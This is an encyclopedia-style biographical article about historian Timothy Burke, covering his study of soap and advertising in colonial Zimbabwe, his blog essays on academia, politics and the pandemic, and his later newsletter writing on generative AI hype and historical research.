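# Timothy Burke: historian of southern Africa, academic blogger and essayist

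## Training as a historian and the book on soap in Zimbabwe

Timothy Burke (born 1964) is a historian of southern Africa who teaches at Swarthmore College, a small liberal arts college in Pennsylvania. Other historians know him for *Lifebuoy Men, Lux Women* (1996), a study of how soap and cosmetics became everyday needs in colonial Zimbabwe. A wider public reads his online writing about culture, politics and academic life, which he has published since 2002, first on the blog Easily Distracted and now in the newsletter Eight by Seven. His subjects there now include generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request). He is not the Florida journalist of the same name.

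Timothy Burke's staff profile at Swarthmore College gives his main field as modern African history and lists books and courses but no degrees. In *Nyamarira That I Loved*, a seminar paper that the Institute of Commonwealth Studies in London published in 1992, he called himself a historian by training and then spent several pages on Marxist economics and French social theory. He had not yet done his fieldwork in Zimbabwe and estimated that the research was less than half finished. The paper's title comes from Tsitsi Dangarembga's novel *Nervous Conditions* (1988), in which a village girl moves into her uncle's clean modern house and misses Nyamarira, the river where she used to bathe.

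Burke was writing about Southern Rhodesia, a British settler colony that became Rhodesia and, in 1980, independent Zimbabwe. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company sent in the first column of settlers in 1890. For most of the next ninety years, a small white minority governed a population of mostly Shona and Ndebele speakers, whom the settlers wanted for their labour.

Burke's other starting point was the history of consumption, which studies what people bought, why they wanted it and what owning it meant to them. By 1990 the field had some well-known books, such as Sidney Mintz's on sugar, but Burke complained that nearly all work on modern consumption dealt with the West. He wanted to study commodification, the process by which things come to be made, sold and wanted as market goods, in a place where it was recent and many people resisted it. Soap suited this purpose because, although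 West Africans had made it from palm oil and ash for centuries, most southern Africans did not use it before the middle or later nineteenth century. A historian could therefore hope to trace how the need for it began.

### A biography of soap

The anthropologist Igor Kopytoff had proposed that a thing can have a "biography", and Burke set out to write one for soap, following it from its arrival in the region to the people who gave it uses and meanings. Advertisements were both evidence of what companies hoped to make Africans want and part of what he had to explain.

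Burke began with commodity fetishism, Karl Marx's term for the way goods on a market take on a character unrelated to their physical properties. Marx held that this character comes from the particular economy that produced the goods, and that it can hide the labour behind them. Burke thought this was only a beginning, because twentieth-century firms made money from a product's meaning as well as from the product itself. To describe this, he borrowed the term "sign value" from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, but warily, because he thought Baudrillard had ended up treating consumption as unconnected to wages or factories. Burke considered that exactly the capitalist account of shopping.

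Judith Williamson's *Decoding Advertisements* (1978) gave Burke something he could use more directly. Williamson treats an advertisement as a puzzle with missing pieces, which the viewer can fill in only from what she already knows. A picture of a grubby shirt and a worried husband, for example, sells soap to someone who has learned that employers judge workers by their shirts. This viewer is neither a free agent weighing up information nor the victim of an all-powerful conspiracy. For a historian, the idea raises the question of what Zimbabweans had learned about dirt, and from whom, before the soap companies advertised to them.

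### Dirt, schools and the settler state

The first two of the book's six chapters address that question, one through colonial ideas of hygiene and the other through schooling and domestic training. The seminar paper had already outlined the argument.

People in the region had kept clean without soap. They bathed regularly where there was enough water, often in groups. They washed their hair with plant saps and their bodies with shrubs called "soap bushes", then applied a gloss of animal fat or castor oil mixed with coloured clay. They also had their own views on smells. In 1859 the missionary Emily Moffat wrote in her diary that a Shona family had laughed at the idea of using eau de cologne against a bad smell, because they thought the cologne itself smelled bad.

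Early European travellers wrote little about African cleanliness. The missionary Robert Moffat hardly mentioned it, though he often used racial insults, and Thomas Morgan Thomas praised the Ndebele for washing thoroughly every day. By the 1890s, settlers, soldiers and a bishop were describing Africans as filthy. They said this first of particular peoples, most harshly of the Shona, and later of Africans as a race. Burke calls this "body racism" and traces it to several causes. The English themselves had only recently come to see regular washing with soap as a duty, so Moffat may have overlooked dirt because he did not much care about it. Ethnographers had begun sorting Africans into physical types. Power mattered just as much. Moffat could travel only because African rulers allowed it, whereas the settlers of the 1890s were subduing a population and conscripting its labour, and they used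 the belief that African bodies were foul to justify controlling them.

Schools turned the belief into routine. A 1903 ordinance required schools for Africans to teach habits of cleanliness. One textbook of the kind used in mission schools taught children that the body was a tool for work, that dirt would spoil it, and that no real Christian would let his body get dirty. Girls and women received the most instruction. The Department of Native Education, new in 1928, had a domestic science branch, and travelling "Home Demonstrators" taught rural women to look after their homes, their families and themselves. As late as 1960, a government column in the African press described how a model housewife, Mrs Chanunorwa, spent her morning washing with warm water and wash cloths and brushing nails.

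Officials had practical motives for the hygiene campaigns. They wanted trained domestic servants and a working class healthy enough to work. Africans in the townships and rural reserves had often lost the water and space they needed for older ways of washing. Disease followed, and hygiene lessons shifted the blame onto the people who fell ill. Burke insists, however, that the campaigns were not a conspiracy to sell soap, although the teachers unintentionally gave people the knowledge that soap advertisements later relied on.

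### From trade goods to an "African market"

Settlers had meanwhile been discussing African "needs" as an economic problem, a discussion the book's third chapter covers along with the older trade in European goods. In 1902 the British South Africa Company asked the colony's business, mining and farming associations how to increase Africans' desire for European articles. It asked because labour was short, and people who wanted things from shops would have to earn wages. One member of the Salisbury Chamber of Commerce suggested showing Africans round museums, but most of those who replied were pessimistic. The colony's economy depended on paying Africans very little, which left them little money to spend on goods.

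Many settlers also disliked the Africans who did become customers. Luise White (1999), in *Sex, Soap, and Colonial Studies*, a review of Burke's book and four others, highlights his evidence that missionaries first feared Africans would never learn to wash clothes and later worried about how much they enjoyed buying clothes. By the late 1930s some Africans took offence at these customers too. When readers complained to newspapers that they were treated with contempt in their best clothes, they were told in reply that top hats and spectacle frames harmed their race.

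Soap had reached many Africans before advertisers did. By the 1910s traders seem to have been selling "blue mottled", a cheap bar that manufacturers made from leftovers and low-grade materials. Buyers chipped pieces off it to wash their bodies and clothes. William Lever, whose firm Lever Brothers later became Unilever, called it the "missionary" of soaps because it started the habit of using soap. Small traders distributed it, in a business that whites called by a name containing a racial slur, and the manufacturers had almost no influence over what buyers thought it was for.

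They tried to gain some after 1945, as the fourth and fifth chapters describe. African wages rose slightly, more people lived in towns, a small urban middle class emerged, and an advertising industry developed that could reach them. Unilever bought the local soap producers in the late 1940s. Manufacturers across the region began to talk of "the African market", but J. E. Maroun, speaking at an advertisers' convention in 1960, called the phrase a dangerous fiction. He told his colleagues that the only African markets were those that somebody had created. He said their task was to change culture, and that they would be offering the African new solutions and "in many cases even new problems".

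Maroun's speech described an ambition, and he had a professional interest in making it sound achievable. Burke also quotes advertisers' worries, which suggest that they had less control over consumers than the speech implied. Speakers complained that Africans in Rhodesia would not buy green radios and that African men shaved without shaving cream. One described a carbolic tooth powder that had sold very well in Ghana, where the makers discovered that people were swallowing it to drive out bad spirits. Marketers had also noticed that segregation made products harder to sell, because Africans would refuse a product sold only to them and whites would avoid one that Africans had widely adopted.

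### Lifebuoy, and Lux beside it

Lifebuoy was a red carbolic soap, meaning that it contained added disinfectant and had a strong, memorable smell. Lever's managers had seen a market for carbolic soap early on. In 1924 one wrote to him from the Congo asking to add a carbolic soap to the local range, because "the native loves the smell of it".

In the 1950s and 1960s, Lifebuoy's advertisers used newspapers for African readers, such as the *Bantu Mirror*, to aim the soap at working men. One campaign ran under the line "The Successful Man Uses Lifebuoy" and pictured a miner, a bricklayer or a clerk. It appealed to anxiety about work in an economy where whites did most of the hiring, and it made sense only to a man who had already met the idea that employers thought him dirty. Another campaign added his wife and children and promised health for the whole family. Marketers in southern Africa came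 to associate carbolic soap like Lifebuoy with African men in particular, and Burke inferred that some of them were using it to mark out who needed disinfecting.

A story on the website of the Commercial Farmers' Union of Zimbabwe, which is not part of Burke's evidence, gives his inference some support, though it is one family's secondhand account. The writer's father worked in Salisbury for the GMB, the state grain marketing board. At a team meeting, his European boss gave every employee a bar of Lifebuoy, the same red soap associated with the successful man. He told them that Africans smelt and that only this soap could cure it, and showed them how to wash their hands. The men found this very offensive but kept quiet because they could not answer back.

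Advertisers pitched Lux, a scented toilet soap, at women. Nimrod Mkele, who lectured the 1959 advertisers' convention on selling to Africans, compared it with Palmolive. Palmolive was the stronger brand among whites and Lux among Africans. Mkele thought this was because Palmolive promised a schoolgirl's rosy complexion, which meant nothing to African women, while Lux promised the looks of film stars, and there were by then African beauty queens. Sunlight, an older household bar, came with cartoon strips about marriage. In one, a woman who cannot find a husband changes her soap and is soon engaged. *Sunlight Soap Has Changed My Life* (1996), Burke's chapter in *Clothing and Difference*, a collection on dress and the body in Africa, takes its title from her words of thanks. He then wrote about marketing and women in *Fork Up And Smile* (1996), an article in the journal *Gender and History*.

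Burke calls soap a "keystone" commodity. Once people accepted that being clean meant using it, a company could divide cleanliness into parts and sell a product for each. Mkele boasted that the ideal African woman's handbag now held more than twenty items, including Lux, cold cream and liquid shoe polish.

Buyers did not keep to the divisions. Mkele himself reported that older people washed their bodies with Sunlight because they found scented toiletries offensive, while the young switched to toilet soaps. Burke also cited the anthropologist David Lan's finding that the *mhondoro*, spirit mediums who took part in the nationalist struggle, avoided strong-smelling soaps. In her 1988 autobiography, the Zimbabwean writer Sekai Nzenza protested at multinationals that put African women in bubble baths to advertise Lux.

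### What buyers made of the goods

In the seminar paper, Burke called the responses of African buyers the most important aspect of his study and the one he could say least about. He expected to learn more from long conversations about daily life than from asking people directly about soap. The book's sixth and last chapter, on toiletries in postwar Zimbabwe, draws on the interviews he did after the paper.

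White reports from the book that consumers found new uses for goods. Toothpaste was a popular skin medicine, and people used margarine as skin cream. White concludes that it may be wrong to speak of "exporting" a consumer culture, because a product that crosses into another culture becomes part of that culture.

White's main example is skin lighteners, creams that white-owned firms sold to Africans and that the government of independent Zimbabwe banned in the 1980s. Almost everyone Burke interviewed had used them when young or knew someone who had. Only a few attributed this to a wish to rise in class. Many more talked about the ban, and said the government had mistaken the use of the creams for an attempt to identify with whites. Men mocked the women who used them ("Fanta face, Coca-Cola legs") and said they made bad wives, which White interprets as a complaint about how the women spent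 their money. She concludes that skin lighteners in Africa were not about whiteness.

The interviews do not support so strong a conclusion. People were recalling their youth after a ban had made the subject political, and some may not have been willing to say that they had once wanted lighter skin for the reason the government supposed. Burke's seminar paper also gives evidence against it, including campaigns that linked the whitening power of detergents and face creams to success, and Nzenza's complaint that the companies had begun telling African women how to make their skin nearer to white. The interviews do show that users had several reasons, including courtship and money, which is enough to rule out inferring buyers' motives from the advertisements.

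In the book, Burke asks how people come to need products they never knew they wanted. He argues that no single group created the need. Missionaries and teachers, for their own purposes, taught that dirt was shameful, traders made cheap bars of soap available, and companies tied brands to fears and hopes people already had. Africans then took up the goods, or refused them, as part of their own quarrels between old and young or husbands and wives. Advertisers had newspapers, contests and travelling cinema vans, yet they often failed to control what people did with a product, which is hard to explain if they manipulated Zimbabweans. But it is also hard to say that consumers chose freely when they faced compulsory hygiene lessons, lost access to water, and employers who might hold a dirty collar against a man.

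Burke also declined to sort real needs from false ones. Soap does clean, and by the 1940s the demand for it was real, but that demand had a history. He thought a historian who separated the useful part of the demand from the manufactured part would lose sight of how people had experienced it.

### Reception and later use

White's review is the most searching, though she is sympathetic to Burke and discloses that she had read an earlier draft of the manuscript. She raises no objections and values his attention to the goods themselves. She argues that historians who study only the images of empire look back towards Europe and tend to take imperialists at their word. Another book she reviews, Anne McClintock's *Imperial Leather*, reproduces advertisements in which Africans stand awed by Pears soap. White thinks these advertisements need rereading now that Burke has shown how freely Africans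 reinterpreted such products.

Rob Kroes, reviewing the book in the *Journal of American History* (1998), also admired Burke's attention to the ironies that arose when African men and women adapted products in their own ways. Timothy Scarnecchia, in the *International Journal of African Historical Studies*, welcomed it as a break with a "one-dimensional" social history of the region. Jeanne Marie Penvenne, in the *Journal of Interdisciplinary History*, thought its greatest contribution was to connect fields that had been separate. These judgements come from a selection that the book's publisher, Duke University Press, uses to promote it, so they are a poor guide to what critics disliked. Even in this selection, Michael O. West, in the *Journal of Social History*, called the book imaginative and lively but expected others to attack as well as praise it.

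Later writers have applied Burke's argument outside Zimbabwe. Historians of advertising in colonial India have drawn on Burke and Douglas Haynes to discuss how far advertisers shaped what people wanted. An essay in The New York Review of Books includes an episode from the book that took place in Ermelo, South Africa, just after the repeal of the law segregating public facilities. When a black reporter got into the town swimming pool, the white lifeguard screamed that he would give him some soap to wash with.

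Burke continued to study Zimbabwe but shifted his focus from goods to people. According to an older Swarthmore College staff page, *Timothy J. Burke*, he was working on a comparative biography of three Zimbabwean chiefs. His current profile describes a book in progress on individual experience and agency in the twentieth century. In it he takes up a question from his work on soap, how far people determine their own actions, and applies it to whole lives.

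## Teaching at Swarthmore and writing Easily Distracted

Burke joined Swarthmore in about 1994, two years before the soap book came out, and has taught there ever since. He rose from associate professor to professor, chaired the history department for seven years and the social sciences division for one, and coordinated the Black Studies programme more than once. The college's board gave him a named chair, the Peggy Chan Professorship, apparently in December 2025. Swarthmore's announcement, *Three Faculty Members Appointed to Endowed Chairs*, gives the title of his book in progress as *Free Agency* and mentions his 2024 essay on African "agency" in the *Journal of Social History*.

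Swarthmore College highlights Burke's surveys of African history and his course on the cultural history of the idea of the future, which an older staff page lists as a first-year seminar. *Older Syllabi*, a page of his course plans from the 1990s, includes courses on the era of the slave trade, methods in African history and the social history of consumption. He told students in the consumption course that his main goal was to have fun, and he had them read about sugar, cigarettes and breakfast cereal and design an imaginary advertising campaign.

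In *Enrollment Management* (2016), a post on his blog, Burke argued that historians should respond to falling history enrolments across the United States by first asking what was wrong with their courses. Many professors blamed parents, career worries or high-school courses that let students feel they had finished with the subject. Burke objected that these explanations were mostly guesses about things no history department could change. He also opposed making history compulsory, because students forced into a course may end up liking the subject less, and every shrinking department would soon want its own requirement.

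From the summer of 2017 until 2022, Burke and Rachel Buurma, who teaches English literature, directed the Aydelotte Foundation, a Swarthmore research centre that studies liberal arts education there and elsewhere. It is named after Frank Aydelotte, the college's president from 1921 to 1940. The college wanted to defend this kind of education against critics who called it impractical, according to Swarthmore College's *$5 Million Gift to Endow The Frank Aydelotte Foundation*. Swarthmore College's *Patricia White Named Next Aydelotte Foundation Director* credits Burke and Buurma with a publishing platform, a podcast, student research fellowships and an initiative on race and racism in the liberal arts. They also set up a first-year seminar. In The Swarthmore Phoenix's *Navigating Uncertain Times* (2025), White, their successor, described one called "Why College", which asks new students why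 they have come to Swarthmore, or to college at all.

### The blog and its readers

Burke began writing about popular culture early. In 1999 he and Kevin Burke published *Saturday Morning Fever*, a book about growing up with television cartoons. In 2001 he gave a conference paper in Bristol on massively multiplayer games, in which large numbers of people share one online world, and then sent it to a cultural studies journal. He found some of the reviewers' comments useful but thought others were meant only to defend a discipline's boundaries. In July 2004 he posted the paper on his blog instead, in what is now the archive *Stale Blog*.

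Burke had written on Usenet and other early discussion systems before he began Easily Distracted in November 2002, coding the pages by hand. He recalled in *Still Distracted, But Not Here* (2021) that he was following the example of a student, Justin Hall, whose website he later assigned in a course on digital media. In May 2005 he moved the blog to WordPress, blogging software that let readers comment, and he wrote more than 1,000 posts there.

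The blog's subtitle was "Culture, Politics, Academia and Other Shiny Objects", and Burke wrote about a wide range of subjects. In a December 2003 post now in *Ancient Blog*, he complained about fantasy novels that recycled Tolkien but defended Tolkien himself against the novelist China Miéville. In April 2005 he wrote about Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged woman whose feeding tube had become the subject of a national political dispute.

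Other academics with blogs soon noticed him. On 19 February 2003 the sociologist Kieran Healy jokingly complained, in *Oh Not Another One*, that he had found yet another interesting blog when he should have been writing articles. He also thought of handing it out to his students. The *Chronicle of Higher Education*, the main American newspaper for university staff, later picked up Burke's enthusiastic review of the film *Ratatouille* and his opinions on his new games console. When the blog closed, Maarja Krusten, a retired federal historian and archivist, told him that several of his posts had prompted posts on her own blog, and that the comments had often added to the discussion.

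### Technology in education

In the early 2010s investors promoted massive open online courses (MOOCs) as a cheap substitute for much of the university. Burke liked digital tools in teaching, and required students in his 2014 course on digital media to comment every week on a class blog, Twitter or Tumblr. But in *Yesterday, All Our MOOC Troubles Seemed So Far Away*, posted on 19 December 2013, he attacked a report on MOOCs by President Obama's science advisers as a "love letter" to venture capitalists. He also thought the report was a year out of date. Sebastian Thrun, the head of the MOOC company Udacity, had just concluded that its courses could not replace existing ways of teaching.

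Burke drew his explanation from history. Each new mass medium had raised hopes of cheap education for everyone and fallen short, because courses taught this way are a form of assisted self-teaching. They work for people who already know what they want to learn and how to go about it, but do little for someone unprepared for calculus. He also resented that MOOCs had drawn money and attention away from "blended learning", in which teachers add digital tools to an ordinary class.

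Burke still saw good uses for MOOCs. They could be improved instruction books, with the author and other readers on hand to help, or meeting places for people with a shared interest. He also took the large enrollments as a sign that many graduates wanted to keep learning and might support public spending on education. He gave no figures for this, and he charitably explained the many dropouts by saying they were busy people.

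He was less patient with AltSchool, a school company from the technology industry. An article about it described a possible system in which cameras would film the pupils a teacher was not attending to, and software would pick out the moments that mattered. In *Apples for the Teacher, Teacher is an Apple* (2015), Burke predicted that the teacher would have to watch hours of footage for no extra pay, because software did not understand what it recorded, and that the job would eventually go to a sweatshop abroad. His view of software was fair in 2015 but is much less so now. His other objection, which has aged better, was that a program like Facebook's feed learns what a person already does and supplies more of it, whereas a pupil needs somebody to point out what she would not have looked for.

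*A Chance to Show Quality* (2016) is about the essays people write to get into college or win a grant. Burke wrote that selectors wanted someone original who also resembled earlier winners, so applicants and their advisers had worked out what to write. He expected "genuine algorithms" to target anything so predictable. He wrote that teachers would have to stop setting standard questions if they disliked getting standard answers.

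Three months later he wrote about artificial intelligence itself. A friend discussing *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film in which a computer seizes control of the world and rules it for humanity's supposed good, had asked how anyone would recognise a "friendly" AI. In *The Instrument of Future Mischief* (2016), Burke answered that such a machine would be frightening mainly because it would reflect what people already do. He wrote out American drone warfare as a program: if the target is verified as a terrorist, kill; if other people are nearby, kill anyway, provided the verification is strong; if the verification turns out to have been wrong, adjust the weighting and repeat. He thought Americans tolerated this because the killings were sporadic and out of sight, and because they saw the victims as legitimate targets. A machine with the same instructions might carry them out everywhere,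 and more often.

He then did the same with "disruption", the business doctrine that prefers future industries to existing ones. A machine applying it consistently would make every product obsolete before anyone could build it. This example does not fit the mirror very well because, as Burke conceded, nobody wants that outcome. People who advocate disruption also have an unwritten sense of where to stop, and his machine goes wrong because it follows the rule without that limit.

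### The establishment and the idea of progress

On 1 February 2017, twelve days after Donald Trump became president, Burke posted *Fighting for the Ancien Regime*. The title refers to the old order that the French Revolution overthrew. Burke argued that educated progressives, many of whom thought of themselves as outsiders, belonged to its modern equivalent and should defend it. His example was the manager of a small Midwestern dance company, a black lesbian earning $40,000 a year. Her job depends on public grants and on professionals who donate because they believe in the arts, so she too is part of the establishment, if only at its edge. He argued that people who think only marginal people are virtuous will be slow to protect institutions they need.

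He had already made part of this case in *All Grasshoppers, No Ants* (2015), about the gossip publisher Gawker Media, where he criticised people who claim to speak from the margins so that they can attack institutions without running any. The 2017 post also listed repairs that institutions needed. Burke argued that they had to be able to act suddenly and visibly, because some of Trump's supporters were simply pleased that something was happening. He also wanted institutions to cut needless training sessions, assessments and procedures, which professionals had learned to tolerate and which often hurt people who had not.

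The essay's discussion of the dance company is more convincing than its claim about who was in the majority. Burke told his readers to accept that they were the centre and the majority, and that the populists were the minority outside. He offered no evidence for this, though his side had lost an election only weeks earlier. A reader could accept everything he says about grants and donors and still doubt that most Americans felt they had a share in the arrangement.

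On 14 August 2017, just after white nationalists marched with torches in Charlottesville, Virginia, Burke opened *When In Truth Did We Win Anything?* with the sentence "Progress is dead." He meant it as Nietzsche had meant the death of God. Nietzsche asked how people could keep their values without God to guarantee them, and Burke asked how they could keep working for a better society without assuming that history was on their side or that earlier victories were permanent. Slavery was abolished, he argued, but it has returned in places, and no law or procedure prevents it from returning elsewhere.

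He just as firmly rejected the opposite story, in which the modern world has been one long catastrophe. He argued that anyone who says nothing has ever changed is also saying that nothing can. He had written at greater length about this habit in *Opt Out* (2016), where he complained that left-wing intellectuals who describe every period as equally terrible cannot explain why a new abuse, such as legalised torture, is worse than the old ones. He concluded the 2017 essay by saying that people should keep walking the road "because we ought to", but he did not explain why we ought to, which is roughly where Nietzsche's question started.

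Burke's interest in how history might have gone differently extended to his teaching, and for some years he had offered a course on counterfactual history. He defended the method in *On Confederate Counterfactuals* (2017), arguing that any claim about a cause already implies that things would have gone differently without it. He was responding to a planned television series in which the South has won the American Civil War. Burke found most such stories nostalgic for the South and suggested others, including one in which the North occupies the South firmly enough after the war to achieve more racial justice. He admitted that the method is harder to use in his own field, because imagining that Africans stopped the European conquest risks blaming them for having failed, while calling the conquest inevitable excuses the conquerors. The post drew 25 comments, the most of any discussed here.

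### Experts and institutions in the pandemic

In *Dialogue and Demand* (August 2019), Burke asked why people who make demands of an institution so often resent an invitation to "dialogue". He borrowed an idea from Moisés Naím's *The End of Power*. Large organisations constantly consult people, but those people can seldom see that their advice had any effect, so they use the one power whose effects are visible, which is to block things. From his own experience at Swarthmore, Burke could list many consultations in which his taking part had made no difference that he could detect, and committees whose year of work had vanished. He had also been on the institution's side when, as department chair, he hired a candidate who was not consistently the students' first choice and then met the students to explain, within limits, how such decisions are made.

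Burke's three essays on Covid-19 show the same distrust of decisions made behind closed doors. The first, *An Actual Trolley Problem*, appeared on 20 March 2020. In the original problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and a bystander can divert it so that it kills someone else. Burke had never thought much of such puzzles. He thought life rarely presents two clear options and time to reason about them, so the puzzles mostly help people tell a flattering story about their choices afterwards. His example was Arthur Harris, the British air marshal who had Dresden firebombed and who, Burke thought, wanted revenge and was not weighing principles. Philosophers could reply that the cases help them separate one moral principle from another, even if nobody ever faces such a choice.

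The pandemic, however, seemed to him a real case. Strict lockdowns would save lives by keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that 2 per cent of those exposed to the virus might die with lockdowns and 8 per cent without. But closing much of the economy would also kill people, through suicide, poverty and lost health care. He thought workers without pay might barely survive three months of lockdown and could not survive ten. He favoured ending lockdowns around June or July in much of the United States and Europe. He wanted the public to make the decision, because epidemiologists would see only an epidemic and economists only a depression.

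He did not say how the public could do this in the few weeks available. The comparison is also looser than his title suggests, because a government has more options than the two positions of a switch. It can shorten a lockdown, ease it or pay people to stay at home, and Burke pointed out that countries with strong safety nets could hold out longer.

In *Masking and the Self-Inflicted Wounds of Expertise*, written on 27 June, Burke argued that most health officials had known from the start that masks would give some protection, yet many told the public until late March that they were useless. He attributed this to three fears: that people would hoard the masks hospitals needed, that they would wear them badly, and that they would feel safe enough to stop keeping their distance. All three rest on the assumption that the public cannot handle a complicated answer. Burke objected that people notice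 when someone is managing them and resist, which confirms the experts' low opinion of them. He held Trump and the Republican Party chiefly responsible for the distrust of science, but thought experts had been contributing to it for years.

Burke wrote that hoarding something that is about to become scarce is rational under capitalism, so officials should have said that capitalism was the problem, even though they could do nothing about it. He wanted experts to adopt something like the doctors' oath to do no harm, and to tell the public what they know, as far as they know it.

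Burke's argument depends on what officials knew, and this part is weaker. He names no official who privately believed in masks, and he concedes that there was little research on how well cloth masks work, so some of the early advice may have reflected honest doubt. Explaining capitalism to the public would not have kept any masks for nurses either. His own principle supports a simpler message, that masks probably help and hospitals need the best ones first.

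When Burke wrote about Africa, he gave readers the detail himself. Lawrence Mead of New York University had published an article attributing black and Hispanic poverty in the United States to passive, conformist cultures from outside the West. Burke answered it in numbered points in *Mucking Out Mead*, posted on 28 July. He pointed out that Igbo-speaking communities in the Niger Delta had no kings between 1600 and 1800, and that men and women there competed for wealth and reputation. The Mali empire had an emperor and a formal hierarchy, but its blacksmiths and bards still had room for ambition. Burke also asked how Mead's theory could account for poor whites in Appalachia, and how anyone could treat slavery as if it had left African cultures intact. The post is very rude, and the insults add nothing to his argument, which the facts already support.

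The last of the pandemic essays, *Values Before Risk Assessment*, followed on 24 August. Burke argues that people should work out what they value before they assess the risks. Risk evaluation, he writes, "should not propose, it should only dispose". He gives the example of someone who sees a film about Everest and feels drawn to the mountain. If they consult a risk manager first, they will hear about deaths and expense, and may never work out what attracted them. Someone who wanted the view could take a cable car in Switzerland, while a less crowded peak in the Andes would suit someone who wanted danger and height better than the safe hill the risk manager has in mind.

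Burke argued that institutions do the opposite because of a form of organisation he called neoliberal, for want of a better word. Such an institution talks publicly about its mission and community but discusses its real problems in confidence. It pursues goals it can measure and must show a small improvement every year. Burke contrasted this with a lighthouse, which does its job by staying lit and doesn't have to prove it is half a per cent better than other lighthouses. The institution avoids working with others for the public good, and believes it is short of money however rich it is. Its lawyers come first because their job is to protect its assets.

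His test case was whether American colleges should reopen that autumn. He wanted them to begin by asking what they valued in an ordinary semester. A college that put a transforming education first might decide to reopen, then find that this conflicted with its duties to vulnerable staff. It would then have to settle the conflict openly. He did not say which decision was right, and he accepted that education can justify some danger, as it does in athletics and field research. He was troubled that colleges had announced tests, masks and plexiglass without explaining why their teaching mattered. His example was an early newspaper article by Christina Paxson, the president of Brown University, which he thought others had copied.

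That is weak evidence of what was discussed in private. Burke himself says colleges keep such discussions confidential, and Paxson may have written about testing because frightened parents wanted to hear about it. Burke's order of questions is also easier for a mountaineer to follow than for a college. A climber risks mainly his own life, while a college that reopens also endangers its cooks and cleaners and their families. It can hardly say how much it values its community before finding out what reopening might do to them.

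### The end of regular posting

Burke formally closed Easily Distracted on 14 June 2021, but he had stopped posting regularly well before then. He said his output had dropped sharply over the previous five years. In October 2018, in *Never Gonna Give You Up*, he admitted that the latest gap in posting was long enough to look like the end, and said one reason was that he was saving some of his ideas for other writing. Comments had also declined, and the three Covid-19 essays drew only seven in total.

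In his farewell post, Burke blamed the speed and intensity of social media. By the time he had an opinion on something, other people had often discussed it exhaustively. The blog's fixed tone and themes had also begun to feel confining, and being distracted was no longer much fun. Early on, a friend who was a successful author had told him that bloggers who wrote so much for free were killing his profession, a problem Burke said he had come to see only later.

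He had since come to a similar view about scholars, and in *On the Deleting of Academia.edu* (2016) he urged them never to give valuable work to a profit-making website in return for attention, because the company would eventually have to sell advertising, services or the work itself. He next moved to Substack, which is also a profit-making company, but there he could charge his readers.

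## Eight by Seven and the essays on AI

By the summer of 2021 Burke was emailing his Substack newsletter, Eight by Seven, to subscribers nearly every day. He sorts the posts with labels at the start of their titles, such as "Academia" for universities, "The News" for politics and "Gastrodome" for cooking. Many also have a subtitle from the nursery rhyme about the days of the week, such as "Thursday's Child Has Far to Go" for an essay sent on a Thursday.

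In an early post, "Academia: Falling Away", Burke wrote that three colleagues, two of them at other institutions, had told him younger professors seemed wary of their colleges and detached from their departments and disciplines. They said this had begun before the pandemic. Burke was cautious about the generalisation but asked whether anyone could blame the younger professors. A new professor on the tenure track, the route to a permanent post, knows that twenty or even fifty other applicants may have been just as well qualified. She may soon sit on a hiring committee and see how much luck was involved. Universities also keep replacing permanent jobs with badly paid temporary ones. Burke thought the people who could improve matters either had not noticed the mood or were unwilling to make the changes.

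The theologian Brad East quoted the opening at length in *Brutalizing academe*. He had experienced little or nothing of the kind himself, but Burke's account reminded him of friends and colleagues who had, and he called it alarmist and true. Three conversations and East's friends are not much evidence that a whole generation is withdrawing. The odds of getting hired explain why young professors might feel this way, but they don't show how many do.

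### Is AI hype?

Burke also writes about generative AI under the "Academia" label. In *Academia: Is AI Hype? (Yes)*, part of a series, he asks whether AI is just meaningless promotion by large technology companies. He answers yes, for now and for the ways companies are deploying it, but promises a different answer later in the week. He excludes programming, because people he trusts tell him AI writes code quickly and accurately, and specialised data analysis, where he is already convinced it has real uses. His answer covers writing, research, images and search, where most people encounter AI.

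Burke first complains that companies have added AI to products whose users never asked for it. He does not need AI when he holds a Zoom meeting or reads a PDF of a student's essay. He compares the added AI to the "special ingredients" that manufacturers put in cosmetics and toothpaste without making them work much better, and he thinks AI companies are trying to create "a simulation of that need" by putting their products everywhere. The idea is close to the subject of his book on soap, which he does not mention.

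This explains unwanted buttons in Zoom better than it explains ChatGPT, which people seek out. Swarthmore's head of digital scholarship considers the college more resistant to AI than most campuses. Even there, 15 per cent of students polled in December 2025 used it daily for coursework, about a quarter used it weekly, and 55 per cent used it once a month or less, according to The Phoenix's *Campus Discussions* (2026).

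Burke then looks at how people use AI. They cheat in courses, spread disinformation, answer routine messages and try to save money on lawyers, often with poor results. He compares some of them to drivers who thought cruise control would steer the car. In his view, AI often seems to work only because nobody examines the output closely, as when instructors have to grade five hundred essays on the same formulaic question. He half-seriously suggests using AI like a bloodhound to find pointless procedures and people who charge others for getting past an obstacle, since one or the other probably exists wherever AI can do the job.

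AI is now a much less reliable bloodhound for pointless work. According to Generative History, a newsletter about AI and historical work, AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) became useful for coding in the winter of 2025–26 and spread to other kinds of knowledge work over the following months. A tool with that range will be able to do plenty of work that somebody needs. Burke had already made an exception for programming, since nobody thinks it is pointless just because AI is good at it.

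Other academics have objected to the word "hype". In *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, Bachman accepts that business people constantly hear extravagant claims about AI, but finds that in academia and the arts, warnings against hype are far more common than hype itself. Burke says that many academics promote AI but names none, so Bachman may well be right about the proportions. That would not make the warnings wrong, and professors also use commercial software such as Zoom.

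The historian Benjamin Breen (2025), in *AI makes the humanities more important, but also a lot weirder*, wrote that AI was already transforming the humanities and that nobody could dismiss this as hype. He was agreeing with D. Graham Burnett, who wrote in The New Yorker that it was madness for universities to forbid the tools and otherwise carry on as before. Burke's view is closer to Breen's than his title suggests. He says in the same essay that he will "ultimately agree" that AI is not hype if the question is what it can do now or soon. He objects to the way companies and universities have introduced it.

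### Historians and beginners

Burke draws on his own experience of historical research to answer academics who recommend AI because it can get through archives quickly. He replies that no crisis requires historians to process more documents faster. Historians change their questions and interpretations as they read, he argues, so they have no use for a service that gives them one final meaning of a document.

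Nils Gilman argues in *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future* that historians who reject large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) are "profoundly mistaken". He says they confuse the present limits of a young technology with what it may become. He thinks the real dangers to the profession are the collapse of research funding, political attacks on universities and the public's lack of interest in the past. He expects careful use of LLMs to make historians better at their work.

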